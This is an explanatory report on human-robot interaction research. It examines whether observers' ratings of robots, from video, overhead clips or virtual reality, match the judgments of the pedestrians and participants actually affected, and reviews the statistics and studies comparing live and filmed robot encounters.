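# Do preferences stated while observing agents match what people want when affected by them?

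## Observers, participants and affected people

Engineers often learn whether a robot or an AI system treats people well by asking someone who watched it deal with another person. For example, a delivery robot might come up behind a pedestrian on a city pavement and pass half a metre from her leg without slowing down. A research group then pays a man to watch a short clip of the pass online, and he rates it towards the "good" end of a scale. His rating and several thousand others shape how the next version of the robot drives, but the pedestrian gives no rating. Researchers can test whether hers would have agreed with his, though the result depends a good deal on how they define agreement.

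Human-robot interaction research, which draws on engineering and psychology, studies such encounters. In this report, an agent is a robot or a piece of software, and an observer judges an agent's behaviour towards another person without being affected by it. The man with the slider is a remote rater, an observer who judges recordings or transcripts, usually online and for pay. A participant interacts with the agent and then judges it, as volunteers do when they walk past a robot in a laboratory and fill in a questionnaire. An affected person is anyone who bears the consequences of the agent's behaviour, such as the customer waiting for dinner or the pedestrian. The pedestrian is also a bystander, because she never chose to use the robot.

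In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) point out that the field concentrates on active users, even though a cleaning or delivery robot may mostly meet people who are not using it, whom they call "incidentally copresent persons". These bystanders can also become participants. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) recorded 29 occasions during 15.5 hours of street observation when a passer-by stepped in to help a robot that was unsure what to do.

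CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reports that Chicago residents are frustrated by delivery robots jamming the pavements. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) instead asked observers. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, they showed 49 people top-down clips of robots moving through rooms, each with a line of text about the robot's errand, and had them score the clips on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They trained a model to predict the scores, and suggest that developers could later train robots to maximise them. Of the 4,427 paths they collected, 4,245 came from simulators, so for most clips there was no affected person to ask.

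Simulation lets researchers show observers dangerous driving without endangering anyone. Recordings let every observer judge the same footage, so differences in their answers should come from the features under study. *M2HRI* (2026), a study of robots with different personalities and memories, had 105 online observers watch videos for this reason.

### What changes between watching and being affected

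Five things can separate the man's judgment from the pedestrian's. One is the medium, or whether a person meets the agent in the same room, in virtual reality, on video or in text. A clip on a laptop doesn't convey the machine's weight and perhaps not its noise. Young, Sung and colleagues (2010) argue in *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* that robots differ from other technology partly because they move by themselves inside people's personal space. A robot on video doesn't enter the viewer's space. Another is viewpoint, the position from which a person sees the behaviour. Half a metre looks more like a clear gap from overhead than from the pavement. Most evaluations of how sociably robots move use a bird's-eye view, according to Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) in *Point of View*.

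Role means whether the judge watches the interaction or takes part in it. The pedestrian has to notice the robot, guess where it is heading and perhaps step aside, and the robot may respond to what she does. The man watching the clip cannot affect what happens in it.

In many surveys, observers also have to imagine how they would feel in the affected person's place. Zeng and colleagues gave 345 people in Germany and Japan one still image of a cleaning robot and a written description of an encounter with it, then asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. The survey was about bystanders, but the respondents were imagining the encounter.

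The remaining difference is stake, which is what the judge personally stands to gain or lose. If the robot hits someone, the rater is not the one hurt. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reports on a woman who alleges that a delivery robot struck her repeatedly and injured her. Affected people's stakes can also conflict, since the customer's dinner comes sooner if the robot does not slow down for pedestrians.

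Most studies that compare watching with taking part change several of these at once. In *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) had some people walk round a laboratory with a robot and others watch footage from a camera on the walkers' chests. A strength of this design is that the camera position keeps the viewpoint roughly constant, but medium, role and population still change together. The researchers recruited the walkers with flyers and by word of mouth, and everyone else through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Any of these differences could explain a gap between the two groups, and the researchers suggest repeating the study with everyone in person.

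Agrawal and colleagues came closer to varying only the viewpoint. Their 24 participants saw identical robot paths from overhead, from the position of the pedestrian nearest the robot, and from that of the pedestrian farthest from it. But the study took place in virtual reality, where the robot could not hurt anyone, so participants had nothing at stake from any viewpoint.

### Preferences, ratings and behaviour

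A researcher comparing the man with the pedestrian can collect three kinds of data. She can ask for a stated preference (which of these two robots would you rather have pass you?), ask for a rating after an experience (how comfortable were you just now?), or record behaviour, such as how far the pedestrian swerved. Each measure has known faults, so none is a sure guide to what people want.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of evidence that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. People can choose A over B, then give B the higher score when rating each separately. The paper does not conclude that stated preferences are worthless. People's answers are probably stable when one option is plainly better, and a preference is more trustworthy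 when the person repeats it later, keeps it under a different wording and acts on it.

A rating given after an experience at least concerns something that happened to the person. It is still retrospective, and Young and colleagues add that it relies on people understanding their own emotions and feeling confident enough to discuss them. Someone embarrassed at having flinched from a knee-high robot may well give a rating that hides their discomfort. The rating also covers only the behaviour the person experienced, not the alternative the robot did not try.

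Observing behaviour avoids the embarrassment, but behaviour can be hard to interpret. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul, walking alongside commercial delivery robots. Pedestrians consistently gave way, while the robots rarely did and used a car-horn sound or a polite recorded voice to clear their path. A person who steps aside for a horn may be content, annoyed or in a hurry, so an engineer who saw only footage of the street might mistake the smooth flow for acceptance.

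The pedestrian's answer draws on things the man has no access to, and she is the one who lives with the result, but her answer is not an infallible standard for judging his. A fair comparison requires asking them both the same kind of question. Otherwise, a difference between choosing and rating can be mistaken for a difference between watching and being affected.

### What it means for two groups to agree

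Suppose observers and affected people rate the same behaviours on the same seven-point scale. Their ratings can match on average, in how they rank the options, or person by person. The invented ratings below show why the distinction matters. One column gives observers' ratings of two ways a robot could overtake a pedestrian, and the other two give two possible sets of ratings from pedestrians the robot has just overtaken.

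| Robot's behaviour | Observers | Pedestrians, level shift | Pedestrians, rank reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed and passes close | 5.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Slows down and swings wide | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Average of the two | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Higher-rated behaviour | Passes close | Passes close | Swings wide |

In a level shift, one group rates every option lower than the other group does, but both rank the options in the same order. The pedestrians here rate every option 1.2 points lower than the observers do, so a designer who builds the higher-rated behaviour builds the close pass whichever group she listens to. In a rank reversal, the groups rank the options differently, so a designer who listens to observers builds the robot that pedestrians like less. A study that compared only the groups' average ratings would find a large gap in the level shift, even though the choice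 stays the same, and perfect agreement in the rank reversal, even though the choice changes.

Level shifts are common among judges of any sort. When four people scored the same 168 images for *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), their average scores ranged from 0.82 to 1.26. The paper reports only differences between conditions, so any bias that applies equally to all conditions cancels out. For the same reason, a level shift does not change which behaviour the designer would choose from the table, but it can change whether either behaviour is judged good enough for a pavement. If the pass mark were 4.8, the observers would approve both behaviours and the harsher pedestrians would approve neither. Agrawal and colleagues object to comparative studies for this reason, because knowing which of two paths people find more sociable does not show whether they find either one sociable.

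Two sets of ratings can agree on order but differ in level, so it helps when a study reports both. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues report that their model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the raters' scores, where 1 means identical order, and differed from them by 0.16 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Both figures measure agreement with people who watched from above, so even if they were perfect, we still wouldn't know the pedestrian's view.

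Agreement person by person is the hardest to establish because the same people have to judge from both positions. A group's totals and its ranking of the options can stay the same even when many members change their minds. For example, if 60 of 100 people prefer the close pass while watching, and 60 prefer it after the robot has overtaken them, 30 people could have switched in each direction.

Order matters so much because of how developers use human judgments to train agents. In a preference comparison, a person says which of two behaviours is better. Developers fit a reward model to many such answers so that the behaviour people chose tends to score higher, and a wider gap in scores means a likelier choice. They then train the agent to earn high scores. Similar methods already steer robots. *HALO* (2025) trained a reward model partly on human preference scores for about 107,000 frames from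 a robot's drives around a Texas campus. In *SPLC*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) replaced human judges, whom they consider costly and subjective, with rules that label one path through a crowd as better than another. The labels therefore reflect the preferences of whoever wrote the rules. A path without a collision beats one with a collision, and otherwise the path that gets further towards the goal wins, with a small adjustment for time spent too near pedestrians.

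### Noise, and the meaning of "no difference"

People do not always agree with themselves, which limits how well any two groups can match. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own past questions, and one reply in each pair drew on personal details about them. Ten of them came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons. They chose the same side 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first called one reply much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. This is a noise ceiling, the rate at which people agree with themselves when asked the same question twice in the same way. Even an annotator who labels at random will agree with themselves half the time, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes.

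The ceiling affects how to interpret a raw agreement figure. If observers matched affected people on 65% of comparisons like these, most of the disagreement on the other 35% would occur even without the difference between watching and being affected. Likewise, if 60 people in 100 changed their preference between watching and being overtaken, about 32 of them might have changed it even if their role had stayed the same.

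If each answer independently matches a person's settled preference with probability *q*, and ties are ignored, two answers from the same person agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so 68% agreement corresponds to *q* = 0.8. A second person with identical tastes and the same unsteadiness would match the first person's answers 68% of the time, while a predictor that always named the settled preference would match 80%. Averaging over many people removes much of this noise, so it limits agreement between group rankings far less than agreement on single answers. The 68% figure is an estimate from ten people.

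Some researchers screen raters by checking whether their repeated ratings agree. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues showed five clips twice and dropped eight people whose two sets of scores barely matched. They also dropped people who differed too much from the average opinion, which is more doubtful for this question. A rater who consistently disliked close passes more than others did could fail that test, yet might have been the best guide to how a nervous pedestrian feels.

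Noise also explains why "no significant difference" does not show that two methods are equivalent. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, and data from a small or noisy study are seldom very surprising. Agrawal and colleagues found no significant difference in sociability ratings between the overhead view and the nearest pedestrian's view (*p* = 0.21). The estimated difference was 0.23 standard deviations, and working back from their test statistic gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.55. The data are therefore as consistent with no difference as with a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, which the same study found between the near and far pedestrians' views and counted as significant.

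Tsoi and colleagues rely on a similar inference. Competence ratings from some video groups differed significantly from those of people who met the real robot, while ratings from people who steered an avatar around a simulation did not. The researchers take this as initial evidence that simulation is the closer substitute. But with 40 people in each group, one difference can be statistically significant and another fall just short, even if the two differences don't reliably differ from each other.

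To show equivalence, a researcher has to set in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. If the margin were 0.2 standard deviations, the overhead view would fail this test because its interval extends to 0.55. With ratings this variable, a study would need about 60 people to pass even if its estimated difference were exactly zero.

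## Watching a robot on a screen and meeting it in the same room

Live trials with robots are slow. In *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* (2006), Woods, Walters and colleagues reported that their largest trial so far had involved 28 people and taken about two months. Recordings reach more people much faster, and the online video study in *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) collected 385 valid responses. Researchers could save a lot of work if people judged a filmed robot as they would judge the same robot in the room. Several groups have tested this by changing the medium while trying to keep everything else the same.

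### A robot approaching a chair

Woods and colleagues divided a conference room at the University of Hertfordshire with a partition. On one side, a volunteer sat in an armchair and asked a robot to bring the television remote control, and the robot approached from the left, the front and the right. On the other side, the volunteer watched a projected film of the robot doing the same for an actor. Fifteen people did both, and about half saw the film first.

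People disliked the robot approaching from the front, both live and on film. Of the 13 people who gave a least-liked direction for each version, 11 named the front after the live trial and 11 named it after the film. The researchers had expected people to like this approach best, because the robot would be in full view all the way.

Their favourite direction was less stable. The table below sorts 14 people by the direction they preferred in each version, leaving out one person who could not choose a direction based on the film.

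| | Preferred left on film | Preferred front on film | Preferred right on film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred left live | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Preferred front live | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preferred right live | 2 | 0 | 5 |

In the live trial, seven people preferred the right, six the left and one the front. The totals from the film were the same, although six of the 14 people had changed their answer. Woods and colleagues found no significant difference with a McNemar-Bowker test. But that test only compares how many people switch from one answer to another with how many switch the other way. The switches here balanced exactly, so the test could not have found a difference.

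Eight of the 14 people (57%) kept the same favourite direction. Given the totals, 44% would have done so even if each person's second answer had nothing to do with their first. For the least-liked direction, the figures were 85% and 74%. Agreement was much further above chance for the robot's speed. Asked whether it was too slow, about right or too fast, 87% of people gave the same answer for both versions, compared with 47% expected by chance. This surprised the researchers, who had thought people might struggle to judge speed from a film.

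Woods and colleagues attribute most of the switching to people not caring much whether the robot came from the left or the right. That is plausible, but each person answered only once per version, so nobody knows how many would have switched between two live trials. Without that baseline, the 57% could mean either that the film changed people's minds or that their preferences were weak to begin with.

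Between 60% and 80% of people, depending on the direction of approach, judged the stopping distance the same way in the film and in person. Some of the disagreement arose because the live robot stopped about half a metre from the nearest part of the person's body. If people had stretched out their legs, it stopped too early for them to reach the remote control. Most of those who said the robot stopped too far away when it approached from the front were sitting this way. The film showed everyone the same stop.

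The Hertfordshire group then repeated the comparison with 42 people. Some volunteers in the pilot had felt tense in the conference room, as if someone were judging them, so the researchers rented a flat and furnished its living room. A robot brought a snack to people who were sitting in the open, sitting at a table, standing in the open or standing with their backs to a wall. Each person went through two of these scenes, each one live and on film, and rated their comfort from 1 to 5, so each scene had 21 people.

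| Scene and direction of approach | Mean comfort, live | Mean comfort, film |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the wall, from the front | 3.33 | 3.62 |
| Back to the wall, from the front left | 4.05 | 4.14 |
| Back to the wall, from the front right | 4.19 | 4.29 |
| At the table, from the front left | 4.40 | 3.88 |
| At the table, from the front right | 4.35 | 4.33 |

In *Evaluating the Behaviour of Domestic Robots Using Video-Based Studies*, Walters, Lohse and colleagues later described the agreement between the live and filmed versions as high, which is fair for comfort. People with their backs to a wall liked the frontal approach least in both. In that position, ratings were 0.09 to 0.29 points higher for the film, a small difference at most. In the pilot, the live ratings were slightly higher, so there is no consistent sign that film makes a robot's approach seem more or less comfortable.

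At the table, the approach from the front left rated highest live, by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the approach from the front right rated highest on film, by 0.45. This is technically a rank reversal, but it hardly matters, because a designer who relied on the film would have chosen an approach that rated only 0.05 points lower live. Approaches from behind rated lowest in both versions.

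The overall agreement between film and live ratings was less clear when people at the table rated how efficiently the robot did its job. After the film, they rated all the frontal approaches as more efficient than the ones from behind (*p* = 0.003), but the same people showed no such preference after the live approaches (*p* = 0.52). But when the film and live ratings were compared directly, only one of the five directions differed significantly, with the approach from the rear right rated more efficient live (*p* = 0.03). If there were no real differences, five independent tests at the 0.05 level would still produce at least one false positive about 23% of the time.

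Still, the film might plausibly have created a preference. Someone sitting at a table can't see a robot coming from behind until it arrives, but the clip opened with a view of the whole scene, so the viewer could watch the robot set off behind the chair and form an opinion of its route. An engineer who used the film to choose efficient routes would have rejected the rear approaches for a reason that people in the chair did not share. Rejecting them would have done no harm here, because they were also the least comfortable approaches in both versions.

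### How far the Hertfordshire result carries

These films gave video a good chance of matching the live trial. Each clip opened with a view of an actress in the scene, then switched to a first-person view for the robot's final approach. Walters and colleagues drew on this experience to set rules for later films. A film should begin with a wide shot to show where the robot and the person are, then stay mainly with the person's point of view. It should never show the robot's own view, because viewers are supposed to empathise with the human. The action should run in real time, without quick cuts. A remote rater who scores bird's-eye clips of a robot crossing a room gets much less help imagining the encounter from the person's position.

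The Hertfordshire films began by showing the robot approaching somebody else, so they differed from the live trials in the viewer's role and stake as well as in the medium. But comfort ratings for the films and the live trials mostly agreed, so none of these differences can have had a large effect on how people ranked the approaches, unless two of them happened to cancel out.

A more serious concern is that the same people took part in both versions. Half of them watched the film after a real robot had approached them from the same directions, so they could answer from memory of how it felt. Remote raters usually have no such memory because they have never met the robot. Comparing only people's first answers, live for one half and film for the other, would avoid this problem but leave only ten or eleven people per scene in each group.

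The snack delivery also suited film because the person asked the robot to come and then sat or stood still while it approached. Woods and colleagues expected film to become a worse substitute as the robot and the person respond to each other more. They cite research on babies, who interact happily with their mothers over live video but become very distressed when shown a recording, because their mothers no longer respond to what they do. A recorded robot doesn't respond to the adults watching it either. A pedestrian who steps left and sees the robot also go left learns how it reacts to her movements, which she couldn't learn from a recording.

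Despite this warning, Walters and colleagues used films to study conversation. They showed 200 people in Germany and Britain a robot touring a flat with an actress, and varied whether it was talkative or reserved. They argued that the timing of movements mattered less for their questions than in other studies. That may be right, and Woods and colleagues had speculated that film might work better for dialogue and appearance than for distance and speed. But the trials that supported the method had tested the direction a robot should approach from, and people who find a talkative robot charming in a clip might find it tiresome when they have to answer it.

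### Watching from the same seat

*User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality* (Mara, Stein and colleagues, 2021) came closer to changing only the medium. At a technology museum in Austria, 120 people watched Roboy, a child-sized humanoid robot, talk with an actor for about four and a half minutes. Roboy reminded the actor about a meeting and searched the web for a motor. A hidden technician operated the robot so it followed the same script every time.

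The researchers randomly assigned people to watch the scene live, through a virtual reality headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen. They placed the cameras where a live viewer would have been, so the viewpoint was the same in every version. Everyone was an observer, including the people in the room with Roboy, so role did not vary either. Each person saw only one version, and none had met Roboy before, so memories of a live encounter could not affect the ratings of a film.

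The medium changed how close the robot, Roboy, seemed. People rated statements such as "Roboy was within my grasp" on a seven-point scale, and the ratings averaged 4.88 live, 4.48 in the headset, 3.86 in 3D and 3.43 on the ordinary screen. The medium made no significant difference to how eerie or likeable they found Roboy, or to whether they would buy such a robot. Ratings of how human Roboy seemed differed significantly only between live (3.53) and the headset (2.91), even though the headset was supposed to be the closest substitute for being there.

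Mara and colleagues planned their study to detect medium or large effects and say that it could have missed small ones. If live viewers and viewers of the ordinary screen had differed by 0.9 standard deviations, with the other two groups halfway between, the study would have had about an 80% chance of detecting it. It could therefore have missed smaller differences that would still matter to a designer.

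The other results give some reason to suspect a small effect on liking. Across all viewers, those who felt closer to the robot tended to like it more, with a correlation of 0.27. Live viewers felt about one standard deviation closer to it than viewers of the ordinary screen did. If feeling close causes liking as strongly as the correlation suggests, live viewers should like Roboy more by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. A study this size would usually miss an effect that small. But liking a robot may instead make people feel closer to it.

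Mara and colleagues suggest that virtual reality might be a reasonable substitute for a robot in the room, at least for scripted conversations like this one, because the two did not differ significantly in how close the robot seemed. But their averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.2 to 1.0 points, so the robot could have seemed a full point closer to live viewers. Roboy also stayed on its stool and never moved towards anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about robots whose weight and speed matter to people in their path.

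### Dealing with a robot over a live link

A robot on a live video link can respond to people, unlike one in a recording, so researchers can make everybody a participant and vary only whether the robot is in the room. In an early experiment of this kind, people worked with a humanoid robot on simple book-moving tasks, either beside it or over a live feed. They readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases. But when it was there in person, they were more likely to comply with an unusual request and gave it more personal space. These differences remained when the researchers added a second video feed, filmed from above, to supply the missing information about depth.

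The obvious explanation for the personal space result is that a robot on a monitor cannot bump into anyone. The result still matters because the designer of a delivery robot needs to know how much room people want, and a screen removes one of their reasons for wanting it. The result for the unusual request is harder to explain by physical risk, since refusing was no more dangerous in the room. People may find it more awkward to refuse a person or robot standing next to them.

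In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), Haring, Satterfield and colleagues made a similar comparison to test how long people would obey. Sixty people practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images, coached by a human, a small humanoid robot or a modified robot vacuum cleaner. The coach was either next to them or on live video from the next room. Participants could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready, but the first four times they asked, the coach urged them to keep practising. The researchers adapted these prompts from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, and in the last one the coach said it was "absolutely essential" to continue. There was no test, and the researchers measured how long people carried on between their first request and their fifth.

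People carried on for an average of 936 seconds with the coach in the room and 700 seconds with the coach on a screen (*p* = 0.054). The 95% confidence interval implied by this test is about zero to eight extra minutes. The difference was narrowly significant after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised before first asking to stop (*p* = 0.047). The number of images people examined did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.18).

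Haring and colleagues call the effect of presence weak. It was smaller than the effect of having a human coach, whom people obeyed for more than twice as long as they obeyed either robot. Four extra minutes of a tedious task is still a substantial difference if it is real, but the experiment had only ten people for each combination of coach and medium. The researchers also excluded seven people who did not finish within the hour. This could have removed some of the most obedient people, because the experiment measured how long they kept going.

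Other experiments have measured performance. In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, 100 people solved puzzles with advice from a robot in the room, a robot on video or a voice alone, or with random advice or none. The robot's physical presence increased how much people learned. People have also been more likely to choose a healthy snack after hearing health advice from a robot in the room than after hearing the same advice from a filmed robot or an on-screen character. In another experiment, however, people remembered less of a conversation with a real robot than with a virtual one, perhaps because the novelty of the real robot distracted them.

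### Two reviews with different answers

In *The benefit of being physically present*, Li (2015) surveyed 33 experiments and concluded that robots are more persuasive and make a better impression in person than on a screen. People also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video. They responded no differently to a physical robot shown on a screen than to a virtual character. Li took this to mean that being in the room matters, rather than merely having a physical body.

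Li reached these conclusions by counting how many experiments had results pointing each way. This method gives a tiny difference among 20 people the same weight as a large one among 200, and it doesn't measure how big the advantage of presence is. Mara and colleagues also found that only four experiments in the survey compared people's impressions of a humanoid robot in the room with their impressions of one on video. They describe a later review of 65 experiments in which only six publications compared a live robot with a video of the same robot, with inconclusive results.

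In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (2025), Esterwood, Guan and colleagues pooled experiments in which people interacted with a robot either in person or through a screen or headset. The outcomes were anthropomorphism (how human the robot seemed), social presence (how much it felt like a real social being) and engagement. For each outcome, they averaged the correlation between the medium and people's scores. Zero means no difference, and negative values appear to mean lower scores for robots that were not in the room.

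| Outcome | Studies | People | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 | 64% |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | 79% |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | 75% |

None of the averages is significantly different from zero, but Esterwood and colleagues' conclusion that robots on screens and in headsets are viable alternatives to robots in the room is stronger than the intervals support. With groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.19 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and one of 0.41 to about 0.9. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, all three outcomes, including anthropomorphism, would fail an equivalence test.

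The last column, I², estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences in their effects rather than chance. For social presence, the correlations had a variance of 0.12. If 79% of that is real, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.3 around their average of −0.12. A new experiment with a different robot or task could then easily find a clear advantage for either the robot in the room or the one on the screen. Esterwood and colleagues accept that chance probably doesn't explain all the variation, and they want researchers to ask when the medium matters instead of whether it does. They removed outliers before calculating these figures, including three of the 12 studies of social presence, but report that this did not significantly change the results.

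The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Esterwood and colleagues did not analyse persuasion or performance, which Li's survey included, and their meta-analysis combined screens with headsets. For screens alone, the average correlation for social presence was −0.25 (interval −0.57 to 0.04), while for virtual reality it was almost exactly zero. Mara and colleagues found a similar pattern in how close Roboy seemed. With seven studies of screens and four of virtual reality, the difference in the meta-analysis could easily be chance, and Esterwood and colleagues think the type of display is unlikely to explain the variation.

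The meta-analysis cannot show whether remote raters are reliable, because it excluded studies in which people did not interact directly with a robot. Even the people who met the robot through a screen interacted with it, so the meta-analysis compares media but does not cover people who only watched. Its criteria would have excluded the experiment with Roboy. The comparison by Tsoi and colleagues cannot answer the question by itself, because people's role changed along with the medium.

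A robot can seem more engaging on average in one medium than in the other without any change in which of its behaviours people prefer. To find a rank reversal, researchers have to show the same set of behaviours in both media and check whether the medium affects ratings of some more than others. The Hertfordshire trials did this for directions of approach. Haring and colleagues did something similar with their three coaches and found no significant sign that being on a screen affected some coaches more than others (*p* = 0.22), though ten people per combination is too few to rule out such an effect. An experiment with one robot following one script cannot test for a reversal, however carefully the researchers match the media.

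### Why behaviour can change when ratings do not

Esterwood and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis in which Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch found that a robot's physical presence affected objective measures but not people's own reports. If that pattern is general, researchers who use questionnaires to compare live and filmed robots will keep getting similar answers for both, even though people act differently around them.

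Ratings can miss a difference between watching a robot and meeting it. Many questionnaires are about what the robot is like, and the robot is the same machine in both media. Someone could rate a robot as equally human-like on a screen and in her kitchen, yet still step back from the one in her kitchen. Comfort ratings are better because they are about the encounter. Rating scales also have no fixed units. Someone who gives a filmed robot 5 out of 7 may be comparing it with other robots she has seen on film, while someone who gives a live robot the same score may be comparing it with household appliances. When different people judge each medium, these different standards can hide a real difference.

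Timing may also matter. People decide how close to stand while the robot is in front of them, but Mara and colleagues took their viewers to another place before giving them the questionnaire, and some of the effect of sitting near Roboy could have worn off by then. The questionnaires may also be part of the problem. Esterwood and colleagues point out that researchers validated many of the field's measures in online studies. Questions that work well for pictures and clips may not pick up what a robot's presence adds.

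However, the evidence for a gap between behaviour and ratings is mixed. In the book-moving experiment, the questionnaire results matched the behaviour, and people reported a more positive interaction with the robot in the room. In the engagement studies that Esterwood and colleagues analysed, the average correlation was −0.17 for observed behaviour, such as where people looked, and −0.08 for self-reports. The difference is in the expected direction, but each figure comes from five studies, and the interval for behaviour runs from −0.61 to 0.26.

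Even when a robot's presence clearly changes people's behaviour, the change may not show what they want. Someone who practises four minutes longer because a robot coach is next to her may resent being pushed. Some of Haring and colleagues' participants talked back to the robot, occasionally in strong language. A rater watching a clip of the same coach might call it encouraging, because he is under no pressure to obey it.

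## The viewpoint from which a robot is seen

In the most careful comparisons of live and filmed robots, researchers put the camera where a live viewer would have been. People who rate how a robot moves through a crowd usually look down instead on a floor plan where the robot and pedestrians are small moving shapes, so they see the robot from a different viewpoint than a pedestrian would, as well as in a different medium.

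### Why so many clips look down from above

Researchers have no single accepted measure of how well a robot moves among people, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023). They therefore rely partly on human ratings. Overhead clips are easy to make because software can draw them from recorded positions without a camera, and they show everyone in the scene at once. Some researchers film from the side instead, which takes little more than a camera and tripod and shows the robot and the person it meets in one shot.

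Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, sent a wheeled robot 24 times through a laboratory with people in it, tracked everyone's movements and turned the tracks into top-down animations. Seventy people then rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it adjusted in advance to avoid collisions. The animations showed speeds, distances and the smoothness of each path clearly. The researchers acknowledge that viewers did not get the feeling of sharing a space with the robot, but still treat their scores as the benchmark for checking formulas that grade robots automatically. Ratings from the people who had been in the room with the robot would have been an obvious second benchmark.

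Raters watching from above notice when a robot gets close to someone. Trepella and colleagues found that scores for friendliness and unobtrusiveness tracked the robot's distance from the nearest person. In Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues' data, scores fell as robots spent more of a run near people, with a rank correlation of −0.42 for time within 0.4 metres and −0.25 for time within 0.8 metres.

But the raters could not see how close the robot looked to the person it passed. If a ten-metre room fills a clip 15 centimetres wide, a half-metre gap is 7.5 millimetres across. Speed also looks different from overhead. If a robot half a metre wide and a pedestrian approach each other head-on, closing the gap at 1.5 metres a second, the overhead clip shows two shapes moving steadily and staying the same size. To the pedestrian, the robot spans about 6 degrees of her view at five metres and 28 degrees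 at one metre, where it grows more than 20 times as fast as it did at five. An overhead viewer, like the viewers of the Hertfordshire films, can also see a robot coming up behind someone before she notices it.

### Signals that need a recipient

It is also hard to tell from above whom a robot is signalling to. *Robot Gaze During Autonomous Navigation and Its Effect on Social Presence* (He, Chan and colleagues) compared a robot that looked along its path in a hallway with one that looked at people. The two might look almost the same from the ceiling, but a person in the hallway is much more likely to notice that one is looking at her.

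A robot can also signal through its path, for example by moving to one side early. Engineers call motion legible when an observer can quickly and confidently infer the robot's intent. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) point out in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* that many studies test legibility on people who only watch, and that engineers usually design the robot to reveal its destination. Someone who meets a robot in a hallway needs to know which side it will pass on, and seldom where it is going.

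In one study, 45 people walked up and down a hallway, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot came the other way. People moved more smoothly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination, particularly if it kept updating the side as they moved. They also rated the robot as more competent and less demanding to deal with when it signalled its passing side. A study that asked observers to guess the robot's destination from a clip would have tested the signal that was less useful to the people walking past it.

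The formula behind this kind of motion also uses an overhead view. In Goyal and colleagues' version, a pedestrian who has seen part of the robot's path believes that it has intention *g* with probability proportional to exp(−*C*/λ), where *C* is the cost of that path for a robot with intention *g* and λ represents how inattentive the pedestrian is. If the path so far costs one unit less for passing on the left than for passing on the right, a pedestrian with λ = 1 is 73% sure that the robot will pass on the left, while one with λ = 10 is only 52% sure. The path is a list of positions on a floor plan, and the formula doesn't depend on where the pedestrian is standing or whether the robot is in sight. Other engineers have added limits to account for a person's field of view.

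### The same path from three positions

In the virtual scene that Agrawal and colleagues built, two groups of three pedestrians walked towards each other while a robot with a movable head drove through. It took either a smooth path or one that changed lanes earlier. Both paths passed 0.95 metres from the nearest pedestrian and about 2.53 metres from the farthest. In a third version, the robot took the early-change path and nodded.

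The 24 participants saw each version from overhead and from both pedestrians' positions, nine scenes in all. After each scene, they rated how warm, trustworthy, likeable and friendly the robot was, which made up its sociability score, and how scary, creepy, uncanny and weird it was, which made up its disturbance score. The table shows the mean scores on a seven-point scale.

| Score and viewpoint | Smooth path | Early lane change | Early lane change with nod |
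|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability, overhead | 3.90 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| Sociability, farthest pedestrian | 3.96 | 4.00 | 4.71 |
| Sociability, nearest pedestrian | 3.15 | 3.50 | 4.48 |
| Disturbance, overhead | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.07 |
| Disturbance, farthest pedestrian | 2.29 | 1.92 | 2.47 |
| Disturbance, nearest pedestrian | 2.80 | 2.51 | 2.91 |

Across the three versions, the average disturbance rating was 2.74 from the nearest pedestrian's position and 2.26 from overhead. The difference of about half a point was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.036). Both averages are in the lower half of the scale, so people did not find the robot very disturbing even from close by.

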